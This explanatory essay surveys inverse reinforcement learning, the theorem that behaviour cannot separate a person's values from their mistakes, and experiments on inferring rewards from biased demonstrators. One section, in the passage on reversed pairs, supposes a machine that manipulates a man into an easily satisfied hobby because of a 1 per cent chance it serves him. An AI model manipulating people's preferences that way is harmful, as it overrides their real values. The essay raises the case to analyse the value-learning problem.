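The first theorem is that for any reward function R and any policy π, there is a planner that turns R into π. The proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. A man who returns every wallet he finds might love honesty, love money or care only about something unrelated to wallets. In the last two cases, his planner would produce the same behaviour whatever he wanted.

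Observing behaviour in more environments does not help here, although it did when the observer knew the decision rule. A planner can ignore the reward function in any number of environments.

### What ignorance of the planner can cost

A machine may have to act on the man's behalf anyway. Mindermann and Armstrong bound how badly it may do using a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward readings are unreliable. In one example, a household robot observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. That reading may be faulty, in which case the robot should bake cakes instead. But the reading for cakes may be the faulty one, and without more information the robot cannot determine which reading is wrong.

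If the true reward and the fault could be anything, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest regret possible. The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, which is 1 − R if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy that collects g over ten steps under R therefore collects 10 − g under the mirror image. A mirrored fault makes the two reward functions produce identical readings.

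Suppose the best policy under R collects 8 and the worst collects 2. Under the mirror image, the worst policy becomes the best and collects 10 − 2 = 8. Our policy, which collects g under R, loses 8 − g if R is true and 8 − (10 − g) = g − 2 if the mirror image is true. These losses add up to 6 whatever g is, so at least one of them is 3 or more, which is half of the largest possible loss.

Mindermann and Armstrong's version replaces the faulty reading with an irrational person's behaviour. Whatever a machine does for the man with the wallets, there is a reward function that fits all his behaviour and under which the machine's action is at least half as bad as the worst thing it could have done.

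This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, and Everitt and colleagues do not find it surprising, because if any fault is possible, the readings have no connection with the truth. They then specified a connection, but found that a loose one may not be enough. In one construction, only two of the doubtful states can give false readings, yet an agent that treats the readings purely as evidence about the true reward can settle permanently in a bad state. With ten doubtful states, it loses 0.9 per step out of a possible 1.

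Mindermann and Armstrong connect the theorem with the is-ought problem, David Hume's argument that nothing about what ought to be follows from premises that concern only what is. Behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". In terms of probability, the chance of seeing a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summing over all planners p

and an observer can't compute it without P(p), the probability of each planner before any behaviour comes in.

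The parallel is loose in one respect, since what a person wants is a fact about them, not a judgement about what they should want. But calling one of their actions a mistake means comparing it with what they should have done given their aims. An observer needs a standard for that comparison, and a record of the person's behaviour does not contain one.

### The reversed pair

Some of the pairs that fit are much more troubling than the lover of pigeons. For any planner p, define its opposite −p as the planner that does with a reward function whatever p would do with the negative of that function. Two minus signs then cancel:

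(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So if (p, R) explains a person's behaviour, (−p, −R) explains it equally well, and it reverses everything the person values.

The last row of the wallet table was such a reversal. We can call the person it describes the perverse man, and his counterpart, who wants to return wallets and usually does, the sensible man. If an observer first thinks the sensible man is 99 times as probable, seeing eight returns and two failures leaves the odds at 99 to 1. Both men have the same chance of producing those results in the order observed, 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067.

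A third man decides by tossing a coin. His chance of producing the same record is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098, about a seventh of the other two men's. After a thousand wallets, 800 of them returned, the evidence against the coin-tosser is more than 10⁸³ to 1, but the odds against the perverse man are still 99 to 1.

Armstrong, in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, calls explanations of this sort "prediction-identical" and compares them to two theories in physics. One is general relativity, and the other is that tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity requires. No experiment could distinguish the two theories, but this doesn't matter to physicists, who can use either to make the same predictions. The choice of explanation does matter for a machine that has to help the man with the wallets, because on one account it should help him find the owners and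 on the other it should help him keep the money.

A small probability that never shrinks can also matter in a less obvious way if the machine is able to change people. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong consider a machine that can override someone's preferences, by manipulative advertising or something worse. Suppose it can leave a man alone, which is worth 6 to him, or talk him into devoting himself to some hobby that is very easy to satisfy. The machine thinks it 99 per cent likely that he would then be the victim of manipulation, with a life worth 5.97 by his real values. It gives 1 per cent to the possibility that the hobby is what he truly wants in those circumstances, and there his life would be worth 10. The expected value of talking him into it is

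0.99 × 5.97 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 6.01

so the machine does it. Both accounts predict exactly what the man does before and after, and his behaviour will never correct the 1 per cent.

### Three empty explanations

Physicists prefer general relativity alone to general relativity plus angels because it is simpler. An observer of human behaviour might hope to apply the same principle, Occam's razor, by choosing the simplest combination of values and mistakes that fits what people do.

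Simplicity is usually measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A simplicity prior then halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in that program. Such priors generally make learning possible despite no-free-lunch theorems like the result about the robot, but Mindermann and Armstrong's main claim is that they fail to do so when the task is to separate values from mistakes.

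They begin with three pairs that fit any policy and explain nothing. Two use a greedy planner, p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function, R_π, which gives 1 to whatever action the person takes and 0 to all others. The third uses a planner, p_π, which returns π whatever the reward function is. For the man who puts off his appointment, these degenerate pairs and the reversed one are as follows.

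| Pair | What the man is like | What a machine would do for him |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | He wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit | Anything, since all outcomes are equal to him |
| (p_g, R_π) | He wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake | Help him put off the appointment |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | He wants to avoid whatever he does and fails every time | Stop him from doing as he is inclined, at lunch as much as at the clinic |
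| (−p, −R) | He wants the opposite of what he really wants and goes about it backwards | Work against his health, if health is what he really wants |

The first three pairs in the table are nearly as simple as any pair that fits. Suppose the program for the simplest pair that fits is a million bits long. One more instruction applies the planner to the reward function to produce the policy. Another sets the reward to zero and turns the policy into a planner that ignores its input, which gives the first pair in the table. If these two instructions together take a hundred bits, this degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits. Similar additions produce the other two. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the pair it reverses.

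This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct account of a human being is the single symbol 0 and every other pair has a very long description. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore state their propositions for a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the conversions above add at most a small number of bits. What makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open question, but the conversions are ordinary operations that any familiar language can express briefly.

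Changing the measure of simplicity does not remove the difficulty. In their appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong add a penalty for running time. The pair with zero reward runs as fast as the policy itself. R_π is slow to use, because a greedy planner has to work out the person's whole policy again for each action it considers, but the other two pairs run nearly as fast if the planner can read the program for the reward function and take a short cut. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner.

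Others have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This requirement excludes all three degenerate pairs but allows mixtures of them. For example, the man could act from habit on weekdays and, at weekends, want to do exactly what he does.

### How much this proves

A degenerate pair can be nearly as simple as the simplest pair and still be far less probable. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, a pair that is ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. So if the sensible account of a person were the simplest pair of all, Occam's razor would pick it even though the degenerate pairs would be only slightly longer. Mindermann and Armstrong's proofs don't rule this out. Ruling it out requires the further claim that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the minimum, which they put forward only as an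 informal conjecture. By "sensible" or "reasonable" they mean consistent with human judgements about what is rational. Nobody can define that exactly, and an exact definition would itself solve the problem.

They support the conjecture with three arguments. The first is that a sensible account of a person contains an enormous amount of detail about bias. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A full account has to include the size of this effect in every situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. Under two of them, the person never makes a mistake, and under the third, he is mistaken by the same amount at every step.

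The second argument is that people disagree about which choices in an experiment are irrational. One person's behaviour can therefore have several sensible explanations, and choosing between them takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain. The third is that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple method of separating values from mistakes for a very long time and have not found one.

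None of these arguments fully establishes the conclusion. They suggest that the sensible account is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and every degenerate pair that fits has to reproduce all of it. Perhaps the shortest way to describe what a person does is to describe what they want and how they pursue it, then derive the behaviour from that. Each degenerate pair would then have to contain the sensible account and would be a little longer than it.

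The same reasoning may also imply that Occam's razor is useless in physics, a conclusion few people draw. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions, but one could also "explain" them by an empty initial state and a law that lists everything that happens. That law can be written using the shortest description of the events, so it is nearly as simple as the real explanation.

Physicists can watch the same laws operate on many different initial conditions, and they can set up new ones. Someone observing a person, however, sees only one planner working on one reward function, and nobody can replace that function to see how the same planner would act on a different one.

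The other reply is that a sensible account must give both the behaviour and a verdict, in every state, on how far the behaviour falls short. If some short program could derive those verdicts from the behaviour, they would add almost nothing to the account's length. If no such program exists, the sensible account must be longer than the behaviour alone, and the degenerate pairs are simpler. Nobody has found such a program, which is some evidence that none exists, though nobody has had a complete human policy to test one on.

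So the claim that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs remains open. But the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, even if the sensible one is the simplest of all. An engineer can write the same controller as a program that maximises benefits or one that minimises losses, and neither version is reliably shorter. Nothing in the program fixes whether its numbers stand for things the person seeks or avoids. Simplicity may favour one pair by a few bits, but which one depends on the programming language, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants to be well or ill.

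### Christiano's version of the problem

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without proving any theorems. He imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this simplified problem wide open.

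Christiano argues that a machine meant only to act as well as an expert doesn't need to infer the expert's values. It needs an accurate model of the expert, which engineers can test by its predictions. To do better than the expert, the machine has to know which parts of the expert's conduct to discard. It can learn this from a model of the expert's errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair". But engineers can't improve that model in the usual way, because predicting more accurately what people do does not show which of their decisions were good.

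The error models in use were very simple, mostly random noise with a bias towards better actions. Christiano thought them adequate in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. He doubted they would work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions result from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and he expected that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be no easier than writing down a complete model of their behaviour.

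Mindermann and Armstrong mention a line of research that treats apparent biases as efficient uses of limited thinking in the environments where humans evolved. This approach might give an observer a principled account of the planner, but it assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for. Christiano says more bluntly that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is reproductive success, and that this is not the answer anyone is looking for.

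The objection about simplicity weakens Christiano's argument less than it weakens the conjecture. Even if the shortest description of a person's behaviour is also the true account of how their brain produces it, that account may well contain dozens of interacting parts, with nothing to mark some as values and the rest as machinery. Someone would still have to decide which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct. Christiano allows that progress in cognitive science might show that the question "wasn't well defined".

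### Assumptions that would break the tie

Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and reward, together with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity. One very weak assumption, that people generally pursue what they want, already rules out the perverse man. *Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes a similar approach, combining a preference for simple goals with the assumption that humans are good at achieving theirs.

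An assumption about people "on the whole" still allows a machine to get particular values backwards. A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee every day and has never taken heroin. A machine might conclude that drinking coffee is a mistake, because the person would rather not depend on it, or that abstaining from heroin is, because anyone who tried it would go on to behave as though they wanted it. With a suitable model of human error, each conclusion fits everything the person does. Most people would accept the first as possible and dismiss the second, without comparing how many bits each takes to describe.

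Even a correct model of the planner may not be enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies agents whose bias, such as hyperbolic discounting, is known to the observer, and shows that IRL in general still cannot infer enough about the reward function to identify the correct optimal policy.

#### Regret and other things people say

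One candidate assumption is that people's expressions of regret are accurate, where "regret" has its everyday meaning and not the technical one in the worst-case theorem. Suppose the man who kept two wallets out of ten says, each time he keeps one, "I wish I had taken it back." An observer who trusts the remark infers that he values returning wallets above keeping them. Since he returns most of them, he must usually act on what he values, so the observer can rule out the perverse man.

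Without the assumption, the remark is just more behaviour. It is still consistent with the perverse man, who wants to keep wallets and to tell everyone so but fails at both. Even with the assumption, we learn only the direction of the man's preference, and β remains as uncertain as before.

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong treats regret as one of the main reasons people credit themselves with particular values. He notes that someone who regrets a decision, rather than its outcome, is also describing themselves as partly irrational, which gives an observer information about the planner. But people sometimes express regret, like other feelings, for show. A man may say he is delighted with a present to please the aunt who gave it to him, or say he is sorry for taking a wallet because he is talking to the police. If an observer adds exceptions for all such cases, the assumption that expressed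 regret reveals values is no longer simple.

Asking people about their values more generally has the same problem, because people lie and are wrong about themselves. One could train a machine on a database of statements labelled as lies or half-truths, but the labels would come from other people, who are also biased. Armstrong's test for any such procedure is whether we would be comfortable using its output as the definition of human values. This demanding test follows from the theorem, because if behaviour cannot show which account is true, our assumption about which one is true partly decides what counts as the person's values.

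#### Deciding what is irrelevant

Logical consistency is another candidate. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C ought to prefer A to C. But Armstrong prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody thinks him irrational, because what people want to eat depends on the time of day. People consider a change of preference irrational when the reason for it should not matter. Judging whether someone is irrational therefore depends mostly on deciding which differences between two situations are irrelevant.

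Armstrong illustrates this with three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. In the second, the seller compliments or insults them, and Armstrong would bet that some pay more after a compliment. In the third, they know that the whole exchange, including any insults, will be broadcast to the world. The change in what they pay could be the same in each version, but Armstrong would call the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between. This is his own judgement rather than data, though many readers will share it. It assumes that people care about their dignity but not about random numbers.

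Even the standard proof of irrationality depends on a view of this kind. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange and can keep trading in a circle until they run out of money. A comment on Armstrong's essay points out that this would be rational for a person who enjoyed the exchanges.

Armstrong proposes starting with emotions and the stories people tell about themselves, in which a few deep concerns count as values and small isolated preferences count as quirks. Researchers would first train a machine to recognise the main emotions and stories, and only then let it interpret what people say about their values. He feels that this would be more stable than letting the machine find its own categories, and less likely to "collapse into pathological behaviour". He offers no test of this, and he concedes that the stories are inconsistent and that different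 people would resolve the inconsistencies differently.

#### Looking inside the person

An observer who could see how somebody reaches a decision would have more evidence. In another appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, kings over tens, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob is betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the low odds that Bob holds those two cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confident manner that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. For this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

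The steps of Alice's reasoning would distinguish the two explanations. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob. This works if an observer can tell which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob. In a program, the variable names might show this, if they mean what they seem to mean, but neurons have no names.

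The poker example also shows that an assumption can be much simpler than the values inferred with it. The rule "find the part of the agent that scores outcomes, check that the rest chooses actions by that score, and report the score" takes one sentence to state, yet it would return the right answer for a large class of programs, including ones with very complicated goals. So even if a sensible account of a human being is as complex as Mindermann and Armstrong believe, the observer need not know most of it in advance. Applied to a brain, this rule would probably find no such part and report nothing. A rule for people would need to include a good deal about how people work.

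### How people manage it

People often distinguish each other's values from their mistakes. When they see a stranger pulling at a door marked "push", they know that he wants to get in. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues note that we infer goals even from actions that fail, which lets us help. They built a program with a similar ability, which models an agent as a planner that does a limited amount of planning, acts, and then plans again.

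This is consistent with the theorem, because the researchers supplied the model of the planner. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that human observers must also share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation, because their judgements often agree even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines.

Agreement does not prove the assumptions correct, but the need to cooperate could explain why people share them. Someone who believed his neighbours wanted the opposite of what they seemed to want would offer them things they push away and hinder them when they asked for help, and he would soon have few friends. Their anger would not refute his belief, since he could attribute it to their perversity, but he would be worse off for holding it. This pressure to interpret people in ways that allow cooperation is weaker when a misinterpretation does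 not harm the person making it.

The agreement is also incomplete. Almost everyone regards anchoring on a random number as a bias. But Mindermann and Armstrong report that in Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People in different cultures also judge the same conduct differently. An observer cannot settle the matter just by asking the person whose values are in question, because people are partly blind to their own biases, and what they report about their values can change with the order of the questions.

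## Experiments with people and agents who choose imperfectly

Most experiments on imperfect choosers use simulated agents because researchers don't know a person's true values. When they write a program to play the person, they know its true reward function and the kinds of mistakes it makes, so they can compare that reward function with the one an observer infers from the program's behaviour. A few experiments involve human volunteers, who either judge somebody else's preferences or pursue a goal that the experimenter sets.

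### Temptation and false beliefs

An observer who treats every departure from optimal choice as random noise will conclude that someone who smokes every day wants to smoke, even if that person wishes they could quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses this example to motivate a model of agents who make two systematic errors. The first is false belief, such as thinking a closed noodle shop is open. The second is hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

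One of their agents, Alice, sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Suppose k is 1 and the donut shop is five steps from her start and gives her 10 on arrival. Suppose also that the cafe is two steps further on and gives her 20 one step after she arrives. At the start, the donuts are worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7 to her and the cafe 20/9 ≈ 2.2, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts are worth 10 and the cafe only 20/4 = 5. Evans and colleagues call Alice a Naive agent because she does not foresee this change of mind. Beth, a Sophisticated agent with similar tastes, foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

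With these numbers, an observer who knows how Alice discounts can infer from her change of course that the cafe is worth between 15 and 40 to her. If it were worth less, she would not have set out for it, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the donuts. An observer who allows only for random noise is likely to conclude that she prefers donuts.

In another test, an agent eats at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking the long way round to the cafe. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, while a model without time inconsistency infers that it prefers donuts. The 0.59 probability rises if the prior gives less weight to large random errors.

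The researchers compared this answer with human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 27 (54 per cent) thought that the agent preferred the cafe. Many people therefore look beyond how often an agent chooses something, but the result does not establish that most do, because coin tosses would often produce a split like this.

Another experiment gave clearer results. After seeing two earlier trips to the cafe, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's route or Beth's, and rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. People who had not seen the earlier trips, and did not know whether the agent had accurate beliefs, more often suggested that the agent was misinformed or liked one shop better. The model also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency. Evans and colleagues nevertheless want a different standard for future work, because they hope machines will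 help people where human choices are far from optimal.

### Learning the errors from data

Evans and colleagues decided in advance which errors their agents could make. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) asked whether an observer could learn these errors instead. They imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

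Their experiment used twelve simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. Five were biased: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic agent that planned only a few steps ahead, one that overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one that underestimated it. The other six were copies of these with Boltzmann noise.

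The observer represented the demonstrator's planner with a neural network that can imitate many ways of planning. Once the network had learned to turn rewards into behaviour, the researchers adjusted the reward until the network's output matched what the demonstrator did. They scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred one.

The theorem about planners and rewards rules out doing this without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues tried two methods that make different ones. The first gave the observer 7,000 tasks with known rewards, from which it learned the planner before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. The second had no known rewards but assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal. It trained a planner network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the demonstrator's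 policies. Both methods also assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward for some of the demonstrators and for the average of all twelve.

| Demonstrator | Observer assumes optimality | Observer assumes Boltzmann rationality | Observer learns the planner from known rewards | Observer learns the planner from a near-optimal start |
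|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Naive with Boltzmann noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. But when Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal start from the second method, its average score fell from 86.4 to 2.6 per cent. Without that start, the method still predicted behaviour better. In new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent with the start. Christiano had warned that predicting people more accurately would not reveal which of their decisions were good, and here the more accurate version learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted.

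The neural network itself introduced error. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner that correctly assumed optimality reached 98.1 per cent, about eleven points more than a network trained on the same assumption. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. But the same planner reached only 8.7 per cent when the demonstrator had Boltzmann noise, which made the assumption wrong.

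In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on behaviour for which the rewards are known. Given a record of behaviour and a state, the network predicts the reward of that state directly, without a planner. They report nearly the highest possible performance on the benchmark of Shah and colleagues, and success with simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations are very poor. The method doesn't require a description of the demonstrators' errors, but the errors have to be of the same kind in training and in use.

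With enough data, their method does as well as any observer could, given the mix of demonstrators in the training set, which acts as the prior. Suppose the training set contains 100 people who all return eight wallets in ten. The labels give the value of returning a wallet as 1 for 99 of them and −1 for one perverse man. A network that minimises squared error will predict 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for anyone who behaves like this. The 99-to-1 odds against perversity come from whoever labelled the training set, and the network has no way to check them.

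### When errors reveal more than good choices

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a person's errors often make their values easier to infer for an observer who understands the errors perfectly. They simulated agents with several biases, including optimism, loss aversion, short-sightedness and an exaggerated belief in their control over chance. In 20 randomly generated MDPs, an observer who knew the agent's bias had to pick out its reward function from 64 candidates. After 30 steps, every bias except the one modelled on loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer did better than with a perfectly rational agent.

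For example, one small maze contains a reward of 4 and a smaller reward worth either 1 or nothing. A rational agent goes round a hole to reach the larger reward in either case, so its route doesn't reveal what the smaller one is worth. An agent that plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1. An observer who knows about this short planning horizon can therefore infer the smaller reward's value from the agent's route.

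Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a driver merging between two slower cars. The driver gave one of four possible weights to keeping up speed, and the observer initially thought them equally likely. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and the observer gained 0.004 units of information. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed drove off the road to overtake, and the observer gained 0.696 units. Narrowing the four weights to two would provide ln 2 ≈ 0.693 units, so the observer had learned roughly which pair the weight belonged to, but not which of the two it was.

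Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. But errors are informative only if the observer understands them. An observer who treated a biased agent as Boltzmann-rational sometimes did worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept to the prior. In one maze, a myopic agent goes for a reward at the bottom because a better one at the top is too far away for it to consider. An observer who assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one, and seeing more of the same behaviour strengthens this mistake.

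In many cases, observers with only a rough idea of the bias did better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This was true of observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength, and of observers who mistook one form of myopia for another. The result is encouraging for the use of psychology in IRL, but it is less clear what happens when a person's main error is one that nobody has thought to model.

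### How accurate the model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how quickly the inferred reward improves as the model of the person becomes more accurate. They measured the model's error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives the right probability for every choice and grows as its predictions get worse. If a person splits their choices 60–40 between two options and the model predicts an even split, the divergence is about 0.02.

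Their first result is that when actions vary continuously, a model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a badly wrong reward. For example, an observer might assume that a person setting a dial between 0 and 1 makes random errors around her preferred setting. This is correct, except that if she prefers the very lowest settings, she is also a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within an interval around 0.9 that is a trillionth of the dial wide. She still lands in that interval less than once in a thousand tries, so the model is nearly right. But if the only recorded setting falls within it, the observer will infer that she likes high settings, when the true model strongly suggests that she likes low ones.

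Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived, because they place the person's quirk exactly where the data happen to be. Their second result excludes them by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

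expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how strongly choices depend on the reward. With a divergence of 0.02 and c = 1, the squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. If c is 0.01, because the person would act in much the same way whatever they wanted, the typical error could be as large as 2.

Hong and colleagues also show that a small mistake about the discount rate can cause only a limited divergence. Skalse and Abate found that even a tiny mistake of that kind can ruin the inferred reward. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume the data determine a single reward function, which excludes hidden potentials like the 1,000 for entering a park. Their bound is also loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 9, hundreds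 of times the divergence in the 60–40 example.

The experimental results are more reassuring than the bound, because the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences did not lead to large errors. In one set of mazes, the demonstrator could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or risk crossing lava to reach a goal of unknown value. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, and others gave too little weight to the future. In another set of experiments, based on the game Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer the position of a landing pad from the flight of a spacecraft whose pilot misjudged its engines' power or had not finished learning to fly.

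Ten volunteers also played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumes they are expert pilots is liable to infer the wrong position for the landing pad. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the volunteers, then gave the observer a model that mixed this program with a near-optimal pilot. The inferred position became more accurate as the imitation program's share of the mixture increased.

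This is some of the best evidence that better models of people lead to better inferences about their goals. However, mixing in the human program moves the model directly towards the right answer, and a psychologist improving a theory of human error has no such guide. The observer also had to infer only one number, in a game where everyone knew the aim was to land.

### People who are still learning

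All these observers assume that the person's policy stays the same while they watch. People often change how they act as they learn, and those changes can show what they want. If a novice's landings move further to the right each day, the pad is probably on the right, even if the novice has crashed every time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer who sees a series of policies and looks for the reward function that explains each change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) takes a similar approach, using a neural network to estimate the reward, and reports success on simple motion-planning problems.

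*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that people who are still learning can reveal more about their preferences than people with a fixed policy, because their early attempts distinguish between rewards that would eventually lead to the same behaviour. Observers who wrongly assumed a fixed policy inferred preferences badly, while those who modelled the person as learning did well in most cases, even when they got the details of the learning process wrong. Chan and colleagues found something similar for biases.

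Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (May 2026) proved in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer under two general assumptions about learning. Their example is a film service whose user is still finding out which genres she likes. She experiences the reward of each film she watches, while the observer sees only her choices. Her policy may change from one evening to the next, but her reward function stays fixed.

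The first assumption is that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average regret per evening approaches zero. If her total regret after T evenings grows like √T, for example, it is 10 after 100 evenings and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The observer can then find her favourite genre simply by guessing each evening that it is the one she chose the evening before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret of these guesses exceeds hers by at most 1.

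The observer cannot learn much else about her. Suppose she chooses a thriller every evening. She has no regret whether she likes only thrillers or likes all genres equally, so her choices don't show which is true. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method of inferring the full reward function, there is a no-regret learner for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to time. The same problem arose with an optimal agent.

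The second assumption is that she chooses by the Boltzmann rule, applied to her current estimates of how much she enjoys each genre, and that these estimates converge on the truth. The observer records the share p(a) of evenings on which she has chosen each genre a, and infers

R(a) = (1/β) × [ln p(a) − the average of ln p over all genres] + a constant

An observer who assumed a fixed policy would use the same formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it still works for someone who is learning, because the evidence from her settled choices eventually outweighs that from her early ones.

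Suppose there are two genres, thrillers are worth 1 more to her than documentaries, and β is 1. For the first 40 evenings she doesn't know which she prefers and chooses at random. After that she knows and picks a thriller 73 per cent of the time. After 100 evenings, about 64 of her choices will have been thrillers, and the observer will infer a difference of ln(0.64/0.36) ≈ 0.57. After 1,000 evenings, the share will be about 72 per cent and the inferred difference about 0.95. An observer who had modelled her as learning could have discounted the first 40 evenings and come closer to the true difference of 1 much sooner.

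The guarantee applies only to errors the observer makes after the person has tried every option, which may take a long time if there are many. It is also weak for options that people seldom choose, because the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest choice probability. And the observer has to know β, so the uncertainty about scale in the wallet example remains.

Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β also keeps making mistakes, however well she knows what she likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose results are purely theoretical, acknowledge that the rule describes an inability to choose the best option, not a way of exploring, and that it does not capture the limits of human reasoning.

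So their work relaxes the assumption of a fixed policy but still assumes fixed preferences. A viewer who watches more and more thrillers may be discovering that she has always liked them or acquiring a taste for them, but under the theorem, every such change counts as a discovery.

### Where the true reward comes from

These experiments are hard to run on people's own values. Chan and colleagues considered asking volunteers for their reward functions and comparing the answers with their behaviour, but saw that this would require trusting either the volunteers' reports or some other inference about what they want. If the researchers were wrong about the biases in those reports, the experiment would confirm their mistake. They instead used simulated agents, whose true rewards they could choose.

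In a simulation, however, the researcher also chooses the errors, such as hyperbolic discounting, optimism or myopic planning, and describes them in a few lines of code. Success with these agents shows that an observer can infer rewards when the researcher has guessed the type of error correctly. Inferring a myopic planner's rewards becomes a serious problem when the observer's model leaves out myopia, and a person may have many biases that no model includes.

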